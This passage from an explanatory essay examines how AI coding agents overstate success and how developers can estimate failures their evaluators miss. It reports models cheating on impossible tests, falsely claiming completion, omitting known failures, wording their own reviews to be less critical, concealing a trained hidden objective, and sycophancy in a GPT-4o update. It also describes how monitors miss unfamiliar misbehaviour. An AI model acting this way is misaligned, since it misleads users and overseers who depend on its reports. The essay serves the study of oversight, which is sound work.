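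Greenblatt found that having another copy of the model review the work gave a reasonable picture in straightforward cases. In harder cases, reviewers sometimes believed write-ups that falsely claimed success, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that arranged their own reviews sometimes worded the instructions in ways that made the reviews less critical. Reviewers' ratings were also a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better.

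Greenblatt once had several agents work separately on raising a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the model didn't point it out, and Greenblatt wasted time on the merged version. When he asked the model about cheating, it immediately confirmed that the approach had cheated.

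He also had the impression that reviewers were worse at judging a project if the agents had already been using periodic reviews to decide what to work on. Cheating seemed more common as well when he ran several attempts at a task and kept the best. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison, but both are what one would expect from the arithmetic of filtering. Choosing among finished attempts is a form of selection, so it can favour failures that the reviewer misses, even without further training of the model.

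### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt tentatively calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency across many kinds of task to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects it is mostly a jumble of habits that earned high rewards in training, not a single coherent goal.

He thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. Suppose a project has ten parts and the model can't do the last one, and graders approve 40% of reports that admit this and 70% of reports that don't mention it. With β at 0.1, the formula for reward training multiplies the ratio of silent omissions to honest reports by *e*³, or about 20. These approval rates are invented, but training will favor silent omissions whenever graders notice an admitted failure more readily than a missing section.

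A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* put the argument more simply: if graders can't distinguish looking successful from being successful, both earn the same reward, and training teaches models to look successful because that takes less effort. But equal rewards alone wouldn't change how often a model does each. The difference in effort also has to affect training somehow, for example because training penalises long attempts. Greenblatt considers this possible. He noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so some of the early stopping may be a learned way of avoiding that limit.

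Evidence for the proposed cause is indirect, because Greenblatt inferred the cause from the models' behaviour and not from Anthropic's training records. Another participant in the discussion built a small word game in which a model had to link words that appear together in common phrases. During training, the model learned to fool the reward model by stressing how common its phrases were. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model, describes an early version that had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but the model's reasoning listed what "the grader probably checks". These examples show that training can teach a model to oversell and that models in training sometimes reason about how their work will be marked, but neither example establishes what caused the failures Greenblatt saw.

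Greenblatt distinguishes this behaviour from deliberate sabotage, in which a model would pursue a hidden aim and try to make the work fail. He compares the behaviour to motivated reasoning in people, and writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, though he does call the false completion sentence a lie. An AI company employee replied that the essay should have made more of the good news, which in the employee's view is that current models don't scheme, seek power or strategically cover up their mistakes. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but was less sure that no model actively works out how to satisfy its training. The disagreement has little bearing on the argument about selection, which doesn't depend on deliberate sabotage.

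### One expert's experience

This evidence comes from one experienced user who gave the models unusually difficult tasks. Many of the tasks were hard to check, and agents often worked on them for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt points out this probably made the problems more common and easier to see, and he expects fewer of them when a person works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Apart from a few rough estimates, he doesn't give rates.

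Other users in the discussion reported similar behaviour. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then, almost always without checking, called the failing test a "pre-existing failure". Another found the problem much worse in Claude than in OpenAI's models, where it had become better or worse from one version to the next. People with complaints are more likely to comment on such an essay, so these reports don't show how common the behaviour is, but they do confirm that it isn't limited to Greenblatt's set-up.

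Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% likely that it would have virtually disappeared. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thought similar behaviour very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.

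### Rates from the companies' own tests

AI companies publish some relevant figures in system cards. Bowkis and colleagues cited two of them, both from coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a developer's review, reproduces Anthropic's figures for how often its models tried to cheat the tests:

| Model | No instruction about cheating | Told not to cheat | Fall, in percentage points |
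|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per figure. If so, the margin of error on a rate of 45% is about 15 percentage points either way, and the differences between models given no instruction could be due to chance. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

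Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also gave models impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. With an instruction not to cheat, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The other figure measures false reports rather than attempts to cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. The rates for the earlier GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 7% and 10%. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour. Any claim of success on an impossible task is false, so the 29% rate doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 makes false reports in ordinary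 work.

An Anthropic test comes closer to Greenblatt's complaint. It gives a model the record of a coding session that went partly wrong, for example because tests failed or a requested feature is missing, and asks for a summary. Some requests include praise for a great job. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises a later system card, reports rates of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. It also reports that Mythos 5 was more likely to present a bug as a "design decision" than to flag it.

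These are large improvements, but the test is easier than the work Greenblatt described. Anthropic warns that the sessions were shorter than many real sessions where the problem occurs, and that the tested model hadn't produced them. Greenblatt had already argued that a fixed set of tests can overstate progress, because models misbehave most at the limit of their abilities and that limit moves with each new model.

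Later reports are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model behind both as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. The card also describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false if the harm seems low.

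OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* acknowledges that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees.

The evaluation organisation METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The result was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, but the choice of what to count as a success still changed the result by a factor of almost 25.

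### Did the models know they had failed?

Perhaps the models couldn't do the work and didn't realise they had failed. A weak programmer who believes a broken program works will also report success, and the remedy is more skill. Greenblatt accepts that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem was lack of ability.

Greenblatt's main evidence against this explanation is that the models often admitted a problem as soon as he asked. Opus 4.5 acknowledged that it hadn't converted the code to be asynchronous. Another time, he had agents write questions that should each have taken several steps to answer, but the questions revealed the result of one step. The model showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw.

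The admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a question can prompt a check that the model hadn't made before, or hint that something is wrong. Greenblatt mentions a model that took a request to look for issues as a sign that there was one, and repeatedly asked him where it was when there was none. Testing how reliable admissions are would require asking the same question about completed work and counting the false confessions. The failed script is better evidence, since the model had just received the error messages when it reported that the job was done.

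The impossible coding tasks are more informative. No model can solve them, yet telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat cut its cheating by almost three quarters. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain why the model cheated when it could have reported that it was stuck.

Anthropic also thinks that lack of ability explains less of models' failure to mention problems than it used to. Early Claude models usually hadn't noticed the problems they failed to mention, but recent models increasingly notice problems and still don't mention them. In one of the company's tests, a program replaced broken measurements with zeros, which distorted the results. In the most common failure, a model noticed that this was questionable but reported the figures anyway. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, while Opus 4.8 never reported a false figure.

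But direct questions don't always work. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. Claude had left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because the uncertainty looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. By then, asking Claude to double-check its work no longer turned up mistakes, and Schwartz decided he would have to check every step himself. In this case, the model may have been unable to recognise what was wrong.

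Both explanations probably apply to some of the failures, and they call for different remedies. If a model has noticed a problem, asking it directly takes little effort and is often sufficient. If it hasn't, the evaluator needs another source of information. Another participant argued that lack of ability could be the more serious danger because it is harder to see. Even a perfectly honest model might produce wrong solutions that look right both to people and to itself.

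### Failures that somebody noticed

Greenblatt's examples show that a grader can miss a failure at first. The unconverted program passed its tests and came with a plausible report, so a grader who checked only those would have approved it, and training would have rewarded it. But Greenblatt could describe only the failures he eventually found, so his examples can't show how many he missed. They also can't establish his broader impression that models are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful.

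Impossible tasks partly avoid this difficulty, but they can't reveal what went unnoticed in a long research project that might have succeeded.

Figures from real use leave out any misbehaviour that the company's checks miss. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This can't be compared with OpenAI's figure of one task in 400, because a task may involve many completions and the companies counted different things.

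OpenAI tested how much its monitor depends on having each kind of misbehaviour described in its instructions. On 21 real transcripts that the company had already labelled as serious misbehaviour, the monitor gave the right warning 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour and ran the monitor again on examples of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated serious or worse, so they might never have seen most misbehaviour of an unfamiliar kind.

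## How missed failures can be estimated

A developer can estimate how many failures there are without finding every one. Biologists estimate how many animals live in a forest without catching them all, and software engineers have used similar methods to estimate undiscovered bugs since the 1970s. Someone who favours the evaluator-relative definition can object that nobody can count failures that nobody noticed, but a standard that includes those failures can still be useful in practice if their number can be estimated.

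A developer can re-grade a sample of approved outputs, plant errors, compare what two evaluators found, or investigate the model itself. The first three methods give numerical estimates, but training on approval tends to undermine their assumptions. Investigating the model is more likely to reveal what causes the missed failures than how many there are.

### Re-grading a sample

Suppose an evaluator judges 10,000 outputs, approves 7,700 and flags 2,300, and a closer check confirms that 1,800 of the flagged outputs are failures. The developer draws 400 of the approved outputs at random and gives them to a stronger evaluator, meaning one with more time, more expertise or an answer key. The stronger evaluator finds 62 failures, so the estimated share of failures among approved outputs, *f*, is 62/400, or 15.5%. For a sample of *n* outputs, the 95% margin of error is about

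$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.155 \times 0.845}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

The true share is therefore probably between 12% and 19%. Among all 7,700 approved outputs, that means about 1,190 missed failures, and probably between 920 and 1,470. Dividing the missed failures by all failures gives the miss rate:

$$\frac{1{,}190}{1{,}190 + 1{,}800} \approx 40\%$$

with a likely range of 34% to 45%. The developer has learned this by re-grading 4% of the outputs and confirming the flags. The draw has to be random, because a sample of outputs that users complained about would contain mostly failures that somebody had already noticed.

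Rare failures are much harder to measure. If the stronger evaluator re-grades 300 approved outputs and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million approved outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one output in 10,000 at least once, the developer would have to re-grade about 30,000 outputs.

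Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, applied the method to real data. Four AI models searched 15,600 company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a cap on the borrower's debt relative to its earnings. Two stronger AI models then read a sample of the filings in full. Among 220 filings where all four original models had found no limit, the stronger models found 16 that contained one. After weighting the sample and adding some cases from a separate check, Gun estimated that the original models were wrong in 5.2% of the filings where all four had found no limit, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. About one in eight of the filings that stated a limit were missed by all four models.

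None of the 16 misses was simple carelessness. In five cases, the limit lay outside the passages that a keyword filter had selected for the models, and in eight, their instructions didn't cover that kind of limit. In another, all four models found the limit, but the sentence stating it ran across a page break, so a program that checked their quotations rejected all four answers. A fifth model reading the same passages under the same rules would probably have missed most of these too. More time or ability is not enough if the stronger evaluator sees only what the first one saw, as with the robot hand and its single camera.

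The stronger evaluator also makes mistakes. Overlooking failures makes the estimate too low, while false alarms can make it far too high, especially when real failures are rare. Suppose 1% of approved outputs are failures and the stronger evaluator catches them all, but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs. It will flag about 3% of the sample, roughly three times the true failure rate.

AI evaluators do sometimes reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI models that review hardware designs and found that they rejected about 22% of the correct ones. Gun separately checked 11 documents on which a strong AI reader had disagreed with the unanimous verdict of twelve other models. The reader was right about two and wrong about seven, and the other two were unclear. Someone should therefore check the failures that the stronger evaluator reports before counting them. In the invented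 example, that means checking 62 outputs.

An AI critic can do the first check for missed failures. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to point out faults in code. It identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", even though most of that data wasn't code.

### Planting known errors

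If no stronger evaluator is available, a developer can put errors into otherwise sound outputs and see how many the evaluator catches. Suppose the evaluator catches 30 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. If it catches real failures at the same rate, its true flags, *T*, are 60% of all the real failures, *N*. Writing *c* for the catch rate,

$$T = cN \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{T}{c}$$

If an evaluator catches 60% of failures and raises 18 true flags, there are 18/0.6 = 30 failures, and the evaluator missed 12. False alarms have to be subtracted from the flag count *T* first, or they will inflate the total.

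A catch rate alone doesn't tell a developer how risky the approved outputs are. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that connects the two:

$$\text{failures among approved outputs} = \frac{\text{overall failure rate} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})}{\text{share approved}}$$

If 30% of outputs fail, and the evaluator misses 40% of those failures and approves 77% of all outputs, then about 16% of the approved outputs are failures (0.30 × 0.40 / 0.77). If only 3% of outputs fail, the same miss rate leaves far fewer failures among the approved outputs.

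Planted errors give an accurate estimate of missed failures only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of the planted errors but only 18 of 30 real failures, or 60%. The estimated total is 18/0.9 = 20 failures, a third too low, and the estimated number of missed failures is 2 instead of 12. In general, the estimated total is the true total multiplied by the catch rate for real failures and divided by the catch rate for planted errors.

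Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in software in 1972. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), later critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Recent tests of AI reviewers support the objection. On the same hardware designs, the reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Because both catch rates are high, using the planted bugs to estimate the total number of real bugs would give a figure only about 4% too low. But the estimated number of missed bugs, which is what a developer wants to know, would be less than a third of the true number. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five AI reviewers of ordinary code and warned that scores on artificial bugs alone may overstate their ability by up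 to 12 times.

Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to catch than bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. However, a rater had already noticed the natural bugs in that comparison, so they were bound to be fairly easy. Any collection of known bugs has this problem. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before adding the code to the main program, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs that nobody has found yet are presumably harder still.

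Training on approval makes this worse, because the failures that remain are increasingly unlike any fixed set of planted errors. A developer who reuses the set could see a steady catch rate of 90% while the catch rate for real failures falls. The two rates can be far apart, as with Wen and colleagues' detector, which worked on planted flaws but not on those that training had produced.

Estimates of missed failures also depend on what counts as catching an error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with expert notes on where the faulty ones go wrong. Some errors were AI models' own mistakes, and experts or models introduced others deliberately. Evaluators first had to say whether a solution was flawed, and then identify the flaw. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4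 at spotting flawed science solutions, but was worse at saying what was wrong with them. On the first task, an evaluator that rejects a flawed solution for an imaginary reason gets credit even though it missed the actual error.

The hardest set contained arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%, although the experts' low agreement suggests some flaws were debatable. Evaluators often use the conclusion as a clue, so they are likely to miss bad reasoning that reaches the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the errors they tested may differ from those of a model that has learned to deceive.

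### Comparing two evaluators

Planted errors are unnecessary if a second evaluator's findings can take their place. Suppose evaluator A finds 40 failures in a set of outputs and evaluator B, working separately, finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. A caught 20 of B's 30 failures, so A's catch rate appears to be two thirds. If A's 40 failures are two thirds of the total, there are 60. Together the evaluators found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so both missed about 10. The general formula is

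$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each evaluator found and *m* is the number they both found. Biologists call the method *capture–recapture*, because they use it on animals that they catch, mark, release and catch again.

The calculation assumes that a failure found by B is no easier for A to find than any other. This is rarely true. Suppose there are 100 failures, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and two evaluators working independently each catch 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 45 failures on average, and they find 32.5 of the same ones, nearly all easy. The formula then puts the total at 45 × 45/32.5, or about 62. By that estimate, about 5 failures went unfound by either evaluator, but the actual number is more than 42.

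The size of the error depends on how much the evaluators' findings overlap beyond chance. If A catches a share *p*₁ of the failures, B catches *p*₂, and they catch the same failure more often than independent evaluators would by an amount *d*, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + d}$$

When *d* is zero, the estimate is right on average. Shared blind spots make *d* positive and the estimate too low. In the example, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are 0.45 and *d* is about 0.12, so the estimate is only 62% of the true number of failures.

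Failures that neither evaluator could ever catch don't affect the estimate. If the set in the first example also contained 40 messages hidden in pictures, A would still find 40 failures and B would still find 30, with 20 found by both, so the estimate would still be 60.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight professional inspectors. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to be useful. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Even this version's estimates were typically 27% too low with three inspectors, though they improved with four or more. The test also somewhat understated how far the estimates fell short, because the "actual" number of defects in some documents included only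 those that engineers had found later in development.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where a mistake in a genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. If A and B each raise ten false alarms about different outputs, the formula gives 50 × 40/20 = 100 failures instead of 60. If both kinds of error occur, they could offset each other and make the estimate look about right by accident.

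### How often AI evaluators miss the same things

Capture–recapture would be very cheap if both evaluators could be AI models, so it is important to know how independent they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that compares two models' actual agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

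$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two models score 0.5 if they should agree on 80% of questions by chance but actually agree on 90%. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for how accurate those models are. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key. It got 51% right, and the small model got 41%.

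Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar result using a different method in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models again had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

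These studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but 2026 research on AI judges has produced similar findings. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges were equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, found that the shared errors persisted when they changed the model family, the wording of the prompt or the random seed used in training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality.

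Some of this overlap may exist only because certain items are hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about its finding that all 32 judges were wrong together on 38 items in one dataset. The cause of the overlap matters to someone who wants to build more varied models, but capture–recapture underestimates the number of failures whether the evaluators share a flaw or the failures are just hard to see.

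More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem if they use only the evaluators' verdicts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy without an answer key usually assume independent errors, so they fail when models share errors. Gun tried one such method on the company filings. It estimated the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong at below one in 10,000, while reading the filings gave about one in 20. Gun also changed a rule that all four models shared, so that limits found in attached loan agreements counted as well as those in the main document. Each model then reported a limit in nearly 3% more of the filings, but disagreement between any two of them changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so comparing their answers would barely have revealed the change.

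Combining people and AI models may help, if they miss different things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and AI models who were choosing studies for a research review. Seven of the 316 relevant studies each appeared in only one set, always one that people had produced. But the list of relevant studies included only those that at least one of the original searches had put forward, so comparing the nine sets could not show how many studies they had all missed.

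### Auditing the model

Investigators can study what training has taught a model to do, rather than check its outputs one by one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game Anthropic used to test this approach in 2025. The organisers invented 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on made-up documents describing them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the faults. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly. The organisers also trained it to conceal this tendency when questioned.

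Four teams, who knew nothing about the training, had about three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward-model faults and list more than 90% of those faults.

| Team | Access | Total hours worked | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
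| 3 | Training data and the model, but no tools for interpreting its internals | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

For the successful teams, the hours are counted until they found the made-up documents in the training data. Teams 1 and 2 found them using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answers, which got it to produce phrases such as "reward model" that the team could search for. Team 4 noticed many strange behaviours, but without the data it couldn't rule out that Anthropic had simply trained the model to do each one. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

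The game was easier than a real audit because the training data contained documents that described the faults. A real model may pick up its evaluators' blind spots from thousands of ratings without any document describing them. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the data, using the sentence Team 1 had given the model, would have turned up one of the documents. The result is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for using any particular tool.

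Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. Once they had trained it to conceal its objective, two indirect ways of questioning that had sometimes worked on Anthropic's version almost never worked. They found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a fault, but they didn't run a game with human teams, so it is unclear whether investigators would have recognised what the pattern meant.

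A successful audit can reveal kinds of failure that nobody knew to look for, which developers can then count by re-grading outputs. An unsuccessful audit doesn't put an upper limit on how common missed failures are. Team 4, for example, worked for more than 70 hours without finding the objective that the model had. Random re-grading can provide a limit for the kinds of failure the evaluator can recognise. If 300 random re-gradings find none, the developer can conclude that such failures affect no more than about 1% of outputs.

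### What remains uncounted

A developer can estimate the number of failures that are reasonably common and that some available check can recognise, even if the original evaluator never would. Examples include hidden bugs in programs, invented quotations and missed clauses in contracts. The developer cannot estimate very rare failures, because no sample of practical size will contain enough of them, or failures that no available check can recognise. For many other failures, the developer can establish a minimum number but not a good upper limit.

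Counting missed failures is a problem for the evaluator-relative definition, and planted errors are harder for its defenders to answer than re-grading. They can say of re-grading that the stronger evaluator merely disagrees with the first, and that Gun measured disagreement. But when a contractor breaks a working program and writes down how, the contractor knows about the bug before any evaluator sees the program. If a reviewer then approves it, the evaluator-relative definition implies that the contractor failed to insert an error.

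The idealised definition fits re-grading well because the stronger evaluator is meant to supply the better-informed verdict. But the number of missed failures found depends on the kind of help the evaluator gets. A reader with a week to study the selected passages would find fewer loan limits than one with an hour and the whole filing. Anyone who reports a miss rate under this definition has to say who did the re-grading and what they could see.

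On the independent definition, all these estimates are partial, and nobody can calculate the total. Supporters of that definition have to accept this, but not knowing the number of failures doesn't mean there are none. Suppose a developer hides messages in 100 pictures and the evaluator approves all of them. The catch rate and the number of true flags are both zero, so the formula for the total gives 0/0. The developer has learned that the evaluator can't see hidden messages, but still doesn't know how many the model has sent.

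## Whether unnoticed failures surface in time to be corrected

A message hidden in a picture may never be found, but many failures have effects that someone can notice later. A faulty payroll program eventually underpays someone who complains, and a traveller with a false booking finds out at the airport. A defender of the evaluator-relative definition could therefore admit that evaluators miss failures but argue that this matters little because someone flags them later. If that always happened, and the delay never did much harm, the definition would be harmless in the long run even if it made today's record of errors wrong.

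The harm depends on how many people a failure reaches before anyone notices. Suppose an assistant falsely confirms 100 flight bookings a day, and travellers start to complain after three days, when about 300 people have false bookings. If the assistant gives 100 people a day advice that damages their health 20 years later, about 730,000 people will have received the advice before the first of them falls ill. Somebody then has to connect the illness to the advice, which is much harder than connecting a missing seat to a booking.

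### When retraining is enough

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano describes when late correction is good enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. If the condition holds, developers don't have to anticipate every tricky case. The system may do badly for a while on new kinds of input, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

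The formal version concerns a system that makes *T* decisions. Let *Uₜ(y)* be the expected value of what follows if the system outputs *y* at decision *t* and behaves as people want from then on. Two numbers describe the stakes. The most that a single decision can change this value is ρ, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from its latest data. Christiano's goal is for the system to lose no more than roughly

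$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

in total, compared with a system that behaved as people wanted throughout. The average loss per decision is then about ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as *T* grows. If ρ is 1 and *k* is 100, it is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million.

To show that retraining can achieve this, Christiano replaces the good system's decisions with the actual system's decisions one at a time. Writing *yₜ** for the good system's output, the total loss is

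$$\sum_t \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Training that reduces the loss on each decision therefore reduces the total loss. For simple learning problems, a standard training method provably stays within the bound. There is no such proof for neural networks, but Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect similar behaviour.

The argument assumes that developers can calculate *Uₜ(y)* exactly, which Christiano calls having "a perfect objective". He accepts that nobody can do this, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He settles for a system that does as well as a good one could expect to, given what it knows at the time. But even this requires an objective that doesn't consistently reward the wrong outputs. Christiano isolated the low-stakes case to work on finding a good objective without also worrying about sudden disasters, and he did not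 suggest that retraining would find one.

A persistent mistake in evaluation adds a loss that retraining doesn't remove. Suppose evaluators always overrate one kind of output, and training on their ratings adds an average loss of 0.05 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the loss from learning has fallen to about 0.01 per decision, but the loss from the mistake is still 0.05.

Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people didn't understand the steps, because things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces".

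The coding agents that Greenblatt described give reason to doubt the view of one later reviewer of the post, who thought existing techniques were good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved. No single unfinished program mattered much, and Anthropic trained a new model between his two sets of experiences, but the newer model cheated more. However, later models did much better on Anthropic's test of honest summaries, so developers can make progress on this kind of failure once they know to measure it.

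### A failure that users noticed within days

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

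OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that produced harmful behaviour in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

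OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and expert testers weren't asked to look for it. Some of those testers still said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

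OpenAI finished the release on Friday and spent the next two days monitoring feedback. By Sunday, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

This is good evidence that failures can surface quickly even after a company's tests have missed them. OpenAI also changed its process, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good.

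But the failure was unusually easy to notice. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many of them could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the same change had arrived gradually over a year of updates, each version might have seemed normal. Participants in Cheng's experiments apparently didn't notice flattery, so users might also miss milder sycophancy if they had nothing to compare it with. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Restoring the previous version also brought back whatever sycophancy it already had.

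The rollback also did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can give encouragement a thumbs-up and regret following it months later, and the original rating will not reflect that regret.

### A failure that took decades

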